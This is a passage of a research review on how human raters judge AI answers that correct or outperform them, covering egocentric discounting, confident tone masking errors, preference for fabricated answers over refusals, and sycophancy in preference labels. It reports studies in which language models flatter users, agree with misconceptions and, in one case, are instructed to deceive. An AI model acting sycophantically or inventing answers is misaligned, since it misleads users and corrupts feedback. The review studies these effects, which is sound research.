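Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that a machine's work can even raise people's confidence. They showed everyone the same piece of work, telling some people that generative AI had made it and others that another survey participant had. They then asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could do better.

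| Work | Confidence when attributed to AI | Confidence when attributed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 |

People who read a Robert Frost poem were more confident that they could improve on it if they thought a machine had written it. After reading a story, 23.5% of those who thought AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. Their extra confidence had little to do with ability. In another experiment, participants who saw a caption attributed to AI thought their own captions were funnier, but independent judges saw no difference.

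Reich and Teeny explain this as a downward comparison. People regard AI as less creative than humans, so they think they can do better than its work. The boost disappeared for the factual paragraph about rain, which participants considered AI and a person about equally good at writing. Many of the answers that raters judge are more like this paragraph than a poem, so people's low opinion of machine creativity does little to protect those raters' self-esteem.

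People can also treat a machine that beats them as a challenge. Spatola and Normand (2020), in *Human vs. machine*, led participants to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had on mental tasks. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes an experiment in which students solved 24 visual puzzles, after which some were falsely told that the machine had outscored them. In the next round, those students reached correct answers faster than the others but did not get more right. Each experiment involved only about 75 students, and people can try harder while still feeling hurt by the loss.

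### Why both sets of results can be right

Much of this evidence is compatible because the experiments compared the machine with different things. Granulo and colleagues compared it with a human replacement, and Reich and Teeny mainly compared it with a human author. Both found that people often cope better with the machine. Asbach and colleagues also compared a machine that had beaten participants with one that had only matched them, and found that people trusted the winning machine less. Losing to a machine could therefore hurt less than losing to a colleague but more than not losing at all.

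A preference label compares two machine answers. A rater who finds machines less threatening than people will feel that way about both answers, so this attitude doesn't favor either one, just as a general dislike of machines doesn't. Self-esteem can bias the label only if one answer threatens the rater more than the other by exposing the rater's shortcomings.

How far people see the machine as a fair standard for themselves helps explain the other differences. Asbach and colleagues asked participants to imagine an AI that had played in the same tournament under the same rules, which makes it easy to see who won. People can't compare themselves as directly with a robot that takes over a whole job, and they may dismiss an AI's poem because they think the AI has never felt anything.

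If machines threaten us less because they are less like us, losing at poker to a human should hurt more than losing to an AI, so participants' preference for the AI should have been larger among those whose counterpart had beaten them. Asbach and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI whether or not their counterpart had beaten them, which is compatible with this prediction but doesn't confirm it. Harari and Amir found that requested help is more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague, which is hard to reconcile with this account because asking a machine for help should hurt less. Norms about returning favours may matter as well as how comparable the helper is to us.

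### If machines come to seem like peers

If seeing machines as unlike ourselves protects our self-esteem, the threat might grow as machines seem more like us. Reich and Teeny tested part of this idea in two further studies of 800 people each, varying how emotionally deep or authentic the creator seemed. Participants felt less confident in their own creativity when the creator seemed deeper or more authentic, and the effect was similar for AI and human creators. People can therefore come to think more highly of machines and lose some of the comfort that their low opinion gave them.

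Familiarity alone did not have this effect. In the poetry experiment, participants who knew more about generative AI or had seen more of its work were not significantly less confident after reading a poem they thought AI had written. But the data are from 2024 and early 2025, and people may rate machine creativity more highly now.

Other evidence on human-like machines is weak. In an experiment in Asbach's dissertation, 613 people bid in an auction against a human opponent, who either had no help or was advised by a person, a human-like AI or an AI that was not human-like. Participants were more likely to bid past a preset limit when the opponent had no help, but the kind of helper made no difference. Making the AI more human-like did not seem to make people more competitive, though the AI advised their rival rather than competing directly.

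*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compares people's responses after friendly chats with AI and after writing a journal. The chats made AI seem more alive, and participants' self-esteem was slightly lower after the chats (2.63) than after journaling (2.72). This is very weak evidence that the chats lowered self-esteem, and journaling may have raised it instead. The chatbot also wasn't outperforming the participants.

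Under Tesser's model, the threat need not keep rising as machines improve. A specialist may see a slightly better machine as a rival, but a far better one as no more relevant to their self-image than a calculator. The genius effect is consistent with this. But Locke also reviews research in which people benefited more reliably from comparing themselves with someone moderately better, while comparison with someone vastly better was more likely to lower their self-evaluation. The harm from a much stronger machine may depend on whether people can dismiss it as a standard for judging themselves.

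### Whether a bruised rater chooses the other answer

Most of these experiments asked participants to imagine a situation. Imagining that an AI beat you at poker is less painful than actually losing to one, so such studies could underestimate the threat. They could also overestimate it, because participants may report how they think people should feel.

Trust scales are even less closely related to preference labels. They measure whether someone would rely on a machine in future, while a label records which of two texts they preferred. A specialist might resent a model for finding a flaw in their argument, decide never to work with it, and still choose the answer describing the flaw.

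One of Reich and Teeny's experiments shows how people can feel outdone and still give praise. They gave 802 people a cartoon with either a weak or a funny caption. Participants' confidence that they could write a better caption averaged 4.11 after the weak one and 2.71 after the funny one, and the drop was similar whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Labelling the caption as AI-written raised confidence by about 0.4 points, less than the funny caption lowered it. Yet participants who saw the funny caption also rated its author's ability at humour much higher, at 5.13 compared with 3.35. However, failing to think of a good joke may not hurt much, and people usually enjoy hearing one.

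*Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025) comes closer to labelling, because its participants rated actual machine text against their own. They wrote advice about a dating problem either before or after reading ChatGPT's advice on it. Those who wrote first rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice slightly higher than those who read it first, at 5.74 compared with 5.46. If a capable machine threatened their pride, they might be expected to rate it lower. Osborne and Bailey suggest that the effort of writing reduced participants' bias against AI.

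Reading ChatGPT's advice before writing their own led participants to rate theirs as less authentic (6.18, compared with 6.45 among those who wrote first). But they had rated ChatGPT's advice before they rated their own, so the experiment cannot show whether an unfavorable comparison with ChatGPT would have led them to rate its advice lower.

Participants did rate ChatGPT's advice lower when they knew its source. When they thought another person had written it, they rated its quality at 6.01, well above the 5.34 they gave their own advice. In the separate experiment where participants knew ChatGPT had written it, they rated the two about equally, at 5.60 and 5.47. The lower rating could reflect reluctance to admit that a machine had outdone them. But participants in another of Osborne and Bailey's experiments also marked down the same text when they thought AI had written it, even though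 they had written no advice of their own. A general bias against AI could therefore explain the difference.

These participants also had no mistake to defend. Dating advice rarely has a single correct answer, so someone whose suggestion was weaker than ChatGPT's could still see their own as sincere and suited to the situation. Someone who has just claimed that glass flows can't excuse the error that way, and may find it harder to judge the machine generously.

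## What raters do when an answer goes beyond their knowledge

When a machine contradicts a rater, the same rule of probability predicts two seemingly opposite reactions, disbelief and deference, without appealing to the rater's pride.

### When a disagreement should change a rater's mind

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a rater is 80% sure of one of them. A machine gives the other. Whether the rater should switch depends on how reliable they think the machine is.

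If a rater is 80% sure of each of their answers to 100 questions, and that confidence is justified, they are right on 80 and wrong on 20. A machine that is right 70% of the time will contradict them on 24 of the questions they got right (30% of 80) and 14 of those they got wrong (70% of 20). The machine is right in only 14 of these 38 disagreements, or 37%, so the rater should keep their own answer when the machine disagrees.

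A machine that is right 90% of the time will give a different answer from the rater on 8 questions the rater got right and 18 the rater got wrong. The machine is right in 69% of these disagreements, so the rater should switch to the machine's answer.

If p is the rater's confidence and r is how reliable they think the machine is, the general formula is:

P(machine is right, given that it disagrees) = (1 − p)r / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

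This is one half when r equals p. A rater should therefore accept a contradiction only if they think the machine's accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own answer. Someone who is 95% sure should hold out against a machine that is right 90% of the time, while someone who is 60% sure should give way to one that is right 70% of the time. Disbelief means holding out, and deference means giving way without checking.

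The calculation assumes that the machine is equally accurate on the questions the rater gets right and the ones the rater gets wrong. If the machine tends to fail on the same hard questions as the rater, it will be right less often than calculated when the two disagree.

Even a rater who follows this rule perfectly will mislabel some answers. They reject all 38 of the 70% machine's contradictions, including 14 that were correct, and accept all 26 of the 90% machine's, including 8 that were false. A developer who noticed the 14 rejected corrections might suspect wounded pride, even though the rater had made the best use of what they knew.

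The formula applies directly when only one answer in a pair takes a position. If answer B agrees with the rater, equal trust in the two answers cancels out, so A can win only if it seems more reliable than B. For example, a rater who thinks answers like A are right 90% of the time and answers like B only 60% will end up 60% sure that A is right. More detail, a clearer explanation or a more confident tone might create such a difference in perceived reliability.

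### Giving one's own opinion too much weight

Real people do not follow the formula exactly. They tend to give advice less weight than it deserves, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets on 17,296 people who estimated a number, saw an adviser's estimate and then revised their own. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice if the adviser's description suggested poor quality, 37% if it was neutral and 48%, still slightly less than halfway, if it suggested high quality. Moving halfway is best when two independent estimates are equally good, because some of the errors cancel out.

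In the two-option calculation, discounting the machine's answer works like overconfidence. A rater who is 80% sure of their own answer and thinks the machine is right 85% of the time should accept the machine's answer when the two disagree, because it has a 59% chance of being right. If the rater acts as though they were 90% sure, they will put that chance at 39% and reject the machine's answer.

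Raters who only partly discount an answer may also end up rejecting it entirely, because a preference label requires them to choose one answer over the other. Someone who guesses that a tower is 100 metres tall and then reads that it is 200 might settle on 137. If they had to choose between 100 and 200, they would presumably pick 100, which is closer to 137.

Researchers disagree about why people discount advice. People may stick too closely to their first estimate, or they may favour it because they know their own reasons and can't see the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* cites evidence against both explanations: people discount advice even when they receive it before seeing the question, or when the situation is unfamiliar and they have few reasons of their own. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports that people consistently favour their existing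 beliefs only when the new information is somebody else's opinion.

Pride is another possible cause. Bailey and colleagues mention a suggestion that people in individualist cultures discount advice partly to protect a favourable view of themselves. They found no effect of individualism, but a culture's individualism is a poor measure of any one person's pride.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, because its participants knew that some of the machines outperformed them. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged its direction. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgment, gave a final answer and learned the correct direction. In the first experiment (46 people analysed), the advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants, who moved their answers only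 36% of the way towards the advice.

One adviser was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. Participants recognised that it was better, and its advice raised their accuracy by 16 points. Yet they gave its judgment less than half the weight, and they would have gained another 12 points by using its advice as well as possible. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand how accurate they and each adviser were, and participants still discounted the advice.

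Participants missed out on the most accuracy when they underweighted the best advisers. This could happen without any resentment of a superior machine, because ignoring good advice always loses more accuracy than ignoring bad advice. Participants also gave more weight to more accurate advisers, though the increase was smaller than it should have been. Resentment might have limited the increase, but the simpler explanation is that people underweight advice in general, including advice from their equals.

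People who overestimate their own skill discount a machine's advice further. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic questions and advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their performance relied on the AI too little. The study also tested a tutorial that gave participants the correct answers and explained why their own choices were wrong.

The tutorial made participants' views of their own performance more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then made somewhat better use of the AI, but those who had underestimated themselves made worse use of it, perhaps because learning that they were better than they had thought made them feel superior to the machine.

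Like an exposing answer, this tutorial showed people their mistakes. The participants with the most to be embarrassed about did not turn against the AI. But the AI had not pointed out the mistakes itself, so they had less reason to resent it.

### Specialists who overrule correct models

The AI system in that experiment was primitive by current standards, but researchers working with language models have since found similar behaviour among people who consider themselves skilled. Logg and colleagues had already found that national security professionals ignored advice that would have improved their forecasts.

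Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to decide whether tutors' comments to students counted as effective praise. On some questions they worked alone, and on others they also saw a verdict from GPT-4, a 2023 model. The researchers arranged for 80% of these verdicts to be right. The table gives the share of participants' judgments that were wrong.

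| Questions | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI verdict | Lay people alone | Lay people with AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

Tutors gained less from the machine's correct verdicts than lay people did, and its wrong verdicts misled them less. This suggests that tutors simply gave its opinion less weight, whether it was right or wrong. If they had mainly resented the machine for outperforming them, they should have resisted it more when it was right.

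Working alone, the tutors answered 70% of questions correctly and the lay people 71%, so the tutors' training gave them no measurable advantage on this task. Their average age was also only 22. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of feeling like an expert more than the effect of actual expertise.

Written reasons made both groups more likely to follow GPT-4, whether it was right or wrong. Answers in preference labelling often include reasons, so raters may discount them less than they would discount a bare verdict.

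In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 people who made personal finance decisions with AI advice. They labeled as experts the roughly one quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that differed from the participant's first choice. The self-rated experts switched to it 38% of the time, and the others 73%. Some of the experts were right to keep their first choice, because each decision had two good options and they may already have chosen one.

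Other participants used an AI that gave no advice on two earlier decisions, which the researchers picked at random. Self-rated experts accepted its later advice 53% of the time. Acceptance among participants who did not rate themselves as experts fell to 68%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing firm opinions against a machine's.

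Other explanations are possible. The researchers told these participants that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, which may have made the advice seem more reliable. But this should have made the other participants more receptive too. A proud expert might also find a machine less irritating if it sometimes gives no advice. The experiment measured mental effort but not hurt pride, so it cannot rule this out.

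Professionals can also reject good advice because they doubt their ability to carry it out. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI correctly recommends a heart failure drug to 50 primary care doctors. If 35 of them override it because they doubt their skill in using the drug, a model that treated each override as a preference would learn that the recommendation was bad. The doctors need not feel insulted by the AI for this to happen. Ordinary raters rarely have to act on the answers they judge, so this problem should mainly affect professionals who give feedback while they work.

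Slight evidence also suggests that specialists like learning something new from a machine. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared simple AI analyses of specialist documents with more elaborate ones that spelled out hidden assumptions. Four experts judged them without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simple analyses, one preferred the elaborate ones and one saw no meaningful difference. The two who preferred the simple analyses complained that the elaborate ones stated things obvious in their field. They seemed to object to hearing what they already knew, rather than to a machine knowing more than they did. Four experts are far too few to settle the matter.

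### Doubts about what a model can do

A rater's choice may also depend on what they think the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes will prefer the longer one.

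One standard model of preferences assumes that raters judge each action as if the agent, here the car, would behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that raters judge it by what they expect the agent to do next. Suppose a safe move gains nothing, while a risky move lets the agent win or lose the same amount, depending on its next choice. A rater who thinks the agent will choose correctly 70% of the time should prefer the risky move, and a rater who thinks it will do so 40% of the time should prefer the safe one. Their labels will differ even though both want the agent to win.

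Dandekar and colleagues tested this by priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities before asking which behaviour they preferred. The priming significantly changed their preferences. In separate simulations, training often worked better when the simulated raters had realistic expectations of the agent than when they assumed it was perfect.

This research concerns sequences of actions, but something similar could happen with written answers. Suppose one answer to the window question calculates how long a pane of glass would take to sag, and another just explains that glass does not flow. A rater who thinks chatbots are bad at arithmetic may distrust the calculation and pick the plainer answer.

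That choice would look like a penalty for displaying competence, but raters should make it less often as they learn what current models can do. If wounded pride were the cause, we would have no reason to expect the penalty to disappear as raters came to think better of the machine, and it might even grow.

### How a confident tone hides errors

Raters who can't check an answer have to judge its reliability from other clues, such as how sure it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers then recorded which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves.

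The crowd workers missed more errors when the answers sounded more confident. Hosking and colleagues report that the workers underestimated the error rate by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers in the models' normal style and 22 for assertive ones.

Other workers scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5. More assertive answers tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers sounded more assertive. Refusing to answer lowered the score by nearly a full point, while factual errors lowered it much less.

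The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, but confidence has also influenced people in newer work. In their 2026 dot experiments, Zonca and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to advisers who expressed more confidence on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

This kind of deference could hide a penalty for answers that expose a rater's ignorance. A blunt, confident correction may convince a rater more easily than a timid one but also make them feel more foolish. Suppose the confident tone adds 0.3 to an answer's score and the embarrassment subtracts 0.2. Against an otherwise equal answer, the correction would win 52% of the time, and a developer would see no sign of the embarrassment.

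Asking raters to judge accuracy separately may not reveal the penalty either. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers marked these as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their poor overall impression of the answer seems to have affected their judgment of its accuracy. In the same way, a rater who felt insulted by a correct answer might sincerely report that it was inaccurate, so some apparent disbelief could come from hurt feelings.

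### Letting a machine's harsh grade stand

People sometimes accept a machine's work even when they can check it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a five-part student exercise graded 5 out of 10, with a list marking each part right or wrong.

For some teachers, the list showed four correct parts, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, it showed only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the 5 to a colleague or an algorithm. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

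When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they were told the original came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they were told it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the algorithm label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

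Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they thought the algorithm was competent, but the evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grades, and on average they rated the algorithm below the colleague, even when the grade was harsh. The gap was smaller for harsh grades than for lenient ones, though, perhaps because people take strictness as a sign of competence.

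These teachers had reason to be protective of their role, and their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet in both cases they overruled the algorithm no more readily than they overruled a colleague. This is evidence against a general urge to assert authority over machines, but the algorithm had judged a student rather than the teachers, so it hadn't exposed any mistake of theirs that might embarrass them.

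Raters labelling preferences might show similar deference if the screen also showed an AI judge's scores. They might then underrate an answer because the AI judge had scored it too low.

### Why people prefer an invented answer to none

People rate a machine's refusals to answer very badly. If they disliked machines that outdo them, they might be expected to rate refusals kindly, because a refusal shows a limit of the machine.

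Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events that the model had no information about. One answer included a disclaimer that ChatGPT might not have the information, and the other was made up. The researchers told participants that one of the answers was false, yet participants preferred the made-up answer in 70% of 355 choices. In a second experiment, participants also had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and they still preferred the made-up answer 68% of the time.

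In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed this with a larger experiment using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 599 participants saw answers to 18 questions. Some answers were true and some were deliberately invented, and most participants also saw a few refusals. They rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, and also rated the accuracy of the true and invented answers.

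Participants found true answers the most satisfying and rated invented answers about 0.75 points lower. Refusals scored far lower than both, and those that gave no reason averaged only 1.2. Participants noticed a difference in accuracy, rating the invented answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones.

But the participants did not know for certain which answers were false. The average accuracy rating across both kinds of answer was 3.5 out of 5, which implies that the invented answers averaged about 3.1. Many participants probably thought an invented answer had a fair chance of being right, and a doubtful answer may well seem more useful than none. This explanation fits the choices in the 2024 experiment less well, because participants there knew that one answer in each pair was false.

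A short explanation, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. When an AI refused some questions, participants rated its answers to the questions it did answer as no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered.

These results count against the idea that raters strongly reward a machine for falling short. Any pleasure that people took in the machine's failure was too small to make up for the missing answer. But a refusal both reveals a limit and leaves the question unanswered, so a person could enjoy seeing the limit and still give a low rating because they didn't get an answer. A fairer test would use questions that participants could already answer, since they would lose little if the machine refused.

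The results are less relevant to whether people penalise answers that expose their own ignorance. Someone can hate being corrected without enjoying a machine's failures, and a refusal doesn't reveal a mistake the user made.

Nahar and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, so some of the true answers probably contradicted what participants believed. Participants still rated true answers the most satisfying on average. However, the researchers did not ask what participants believed beforehand, so the ratings cannot show whether people who held a misconception liked the true answer less than people who already knew it.

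## How people rate answers that correct them

People who judge AI answers tend to favour the ones that agree with the user. This tendency is slight in a large set of preference labels but seems stronger when people talk to a chatbot about their own lives. Hurt pride could explain it, but so could disbelief in the correction, its blunt tone or a liking for warmth, just as easily. Few of the studies showed raters that they didn't know something.

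### What raters rewarded in 15,000 comparisons

*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, a paper from Anthropic, was the first close look at real labels. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that the company had collected to make its models more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user.

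They then worked out how much each feature influenced raters' choices, using this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature than answer B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with the difference between the two scores written as a weighted sum of features. The method, Bayesian logistic regression, starts from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then adjusts the weights to fit the labels.

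On new comparisons, the 23-feature formula predicted raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, almost as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

In the main ranking by Sharma and colleagues, matching the user's beliefs best predicted which answer people preferred, followed by sounding authoritative, being empathetic, being relevant and being truthful. When they repeated the analysis without some of the data, and again without some of the features, matching the user's beliefs stayed near the top, although sounding authoritative sometimes overtook it. An answer that led on the strongest feature and was level on all the others would be preferred about 56% of the time, rather than 50%.

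A win rate of 56% corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, so the 0.2 penalty for exposing answers in the earlier invented example would nearly match the strongest influence in this data. A penalty for wounded pride could be real but much smaller.

Raters have to choose between truth and agreement only when the user is wrong. If agreement had a weight of 0.24 and truth a weight of 0.16, a false answer that agrees with the user would beat a true answer that corrects them 52% of the time, all else equal. The weight for truth is invented, but the example shows how raters who value truth can still choose falsehoods slightly more often than not.

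Authoritative answers ranked high, which counts against the idea that raters dislike any machine that seems superior. However, GPT-4's instructions described such answers as confident, commanding or forceful, and possibly short on nuance, so the feature measures manner more than knowledge. Informativeness and rigor are closer to a display of competence, and they ranked in the middle. Contradiction and displayed competence need separate tests because an answer can be forceful and still agree with the user, and raters who prefer agreement may be happy with a machine that sounds like an expert.

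The reward for agreement isn't necessarily a sign of hurt pride either. The feature covered the user's preferences as well as their beliefs, stated or implied. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, raters should prefer a recipe for bean stew to one for beef stew, so some of the effect comes from answers that serve the user better. Disbelief could explain some of the rest, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the answer that repeats it is accurate.

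The crowd workers who produced this dataset chatted with the model and chose between its replies, so some corrections must have exposed their mistakes. But none of the 23 features recorded whether a reply corrected the worker or whether the worker had been wrong. Any penalty for exposing a worker's mistake would be mixed in with the effects of agreement, empathy and politeness. The dataset also dates from 2022, when raters had much less to learn from models.

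### Misconceptions that belong to someone else

To test corrections directly, Sharma and colleagues also compiled 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks what the assistant thinks. In one prompt, the user believes that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. The truthful answer explains that the atmosphere scatters blue light, which makes the sun look yellow from the ground. The sycophantic answer agrees with the user and claims that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white.

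Five crowd workers judged each pair, making 1,330 comparisons in total, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but it lost more often when the misconception was harder. The researchers had sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the model Claude 2's estimates of how likely each was to be true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief about the sun.

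The test put truthful answers at a disadvantage. To produce each sycophantic answer, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive people, then used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. They did not select the truthful answers this way. They also acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions in the test may be true, and a worker who rejected a "correction" of one of those would have been right.

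Disbelief can explain why harder misconceptions beat the truth more often, because more workers probably held them. If workers chose the answer that matched their existing beliefs, the truth would win 90% of the time against a myth that one worker in ten believed, and 50% of the time against a myth that half believed. Persuasion would have the same effect, since a worker with no opinion about the sun's colour might find the story about camera filters convincing.

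Hurt pride was unlikely to influence the choice, because these workers were judging a stranger's belief, and any who shared it could change their minds without anyone knowing. The experiment would have been a better test of pride if the workers had first said what they believed.

The reward model behind Claude 2, which learned from both human and AI judgments, offers a further clue. The researchers had it score the sycophantic answers and two kinds of truthful answer: curt ones, such as "That seems wrong to me," and ones that explained the mistake. It scored the sycophantic answer above the curt one for 95% of misconceptions. Truthful answers that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic ones, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

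An explained correction contradicts the user as plainly as a curt one and reveals more of what they didn't know. If the reward model had learned from the labels to penalise answers heavily for exposing users' ignorance, the explanation should have helped less than it did. But the curt answers were also far less useful, so this comparison could easily hide a small penalty.

### When the rater is the one in the wrong

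People have more at stake when an answer criticises something they did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being someone whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They did not know the verdict, and read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 people talked to either an affirming or a critical chatbot about a real conflict from their own past.

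In all three experiments, participants rated the affirming replies higher, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint of the same title that participants rated the quality of affirming replies about 9% higher, both in the first experiment on imagined disputes and in the one on real conflicts.

The replies affected participants' views of themselves much more. Those who read the affirming reply considered themselves more in the right than those who read the critical one, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. According to the technology site The Decoder, 75% of participants who read critical replies apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who read affirming replies. Many people therefore seem to have accepted the criticism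 and still rated it fairly well.

Hurt pride could well contribute to the 9% gap, because the critical reply told people that they had behaved badly. This should hurt more when people really did the thing than when they only imagined doing it, yet the gap was about the same in both cases. The comparison is rough, because the researchers steered participants towards recalling ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts of their own. Participants may also have disbelieved the critical reply. Someone who thinks they behaved well will consider it bad advice, and no fact could settle the matter.

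Tone doesn't seem to be the main reason participants preferred affirmation. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers wrote both kinds of reply in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral, machine-like one. The preference remained after they accounted for style. The Decoder reports that style had a moderate effect on people's moral trust in the AI, so warmth may also have increased goodwill somewhat.

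The other imagined dispute experiment is the most relevant to discomfort with machines. Its 801 participants read identical replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Cheng and colleagues found that the supposed source made no significant difference to how much the reply changed people's views of their own conduct. Participants also still preferred affirmation when the researchers controlled for the source. This looks more like a general liking for support than a dislike of being corrected by a machine.

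However, the critical replies pointed out a moral failing rather than a lack of knowledge. A person can accept that they were rude to a friend without feeling less clever than the chatbot.

### Seeking affirmation or avoiding criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism, so the gap in ratings could mean that people like affirmation, dislike criticism, or both. The wounded-pride hypothesis concerns only the dislike of criticism. Including an assistant that neither affirms nor criticises can help separate the two effects.

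In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then discuss it briefly with each of three assistants. One affirmed the person's views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. The assistants had no labels and appeared in random order. When participants chose which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the affirming one, well above the third expected by chance.

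The test statistic in the paper implies that 273 people chose the affirming assistant and that the impartial and challenging assistants received 125 and 102 votes, though it doesn't show which of them got more. The difference between those two is small enough to be due to chance. If people had mainly wanted to avoid criticism, the impartial assistant should have been much more popular than the challenging one. The near tie isn't conclusive, because the people who most disliked criticism may all have chosen the affirming assistant, which also spared them criticism. But it suggests that affirmation attracted people at least as much as criticism put them off.

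The preference for the affirming assistant was also much stronger than the one in Anthropic's labels. The standard way to extend the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options is to assume that people choose each option in proportion to its appeal. On that assumption, the affirming assistant would beat either rival alone 69% to 73% of the time. In Anthropic's labels, an answer that matches the user's beliefs would win at most 56% of the time.

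Several differences could account for this. The researchers designed the affirming assistant to support the user throughout, whereas one answer in a labelled pair may agree with the user only slightly more than the other. The label analysis also separated agreement from other attractive features, such as empathy. Finally, the participants were choosing a companion for a conversation about their own problems rather than the better of two answers.

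Their reasons support this last explanation. People who chose the affirming assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the affirming assistant earned higher ratings than the impartial one for emotional support and for making people feel good about themselves, but not for information. The wording of a labelling question may therefore strongly affect which answer raters choose. A rater who prefers talking to the affirming assistant might still choose another assistant's answer when asked which is more informative.

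The appeal of affirmation doesn't seem to depend on novelty. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom had no assistant. Throughout, people with the affirming assistant reported feeling more understood and found their conversations more helpful than people with either of the other two assistants did.

The most natural explanation for these results is that people like warmth. All three assistants had the same instructions about tone, but the researchers removed any validating language from the impartial assistant's replies in a second step, which may have made it seem cold. Disbelief is less likely to explain why people preferred affirmation to impartiality, because the impartial assistant didn't tell anyone they were wrong. It didn't expose anyone's ignorance either. The challenging assistant pointed out flaws in people's reasoning, which could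 hurt, but the topics were things like relationships and habits, and people could reasonably think they knew their own lives better than a chatbot did.

### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026) examine accuracy more directly in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and they gave the default version no special instructions.

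The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to questions about common misconceptions and argued for different ones. Another test measured how often the model accepted the assumptions behind a user's request for advice or statement of opinion.
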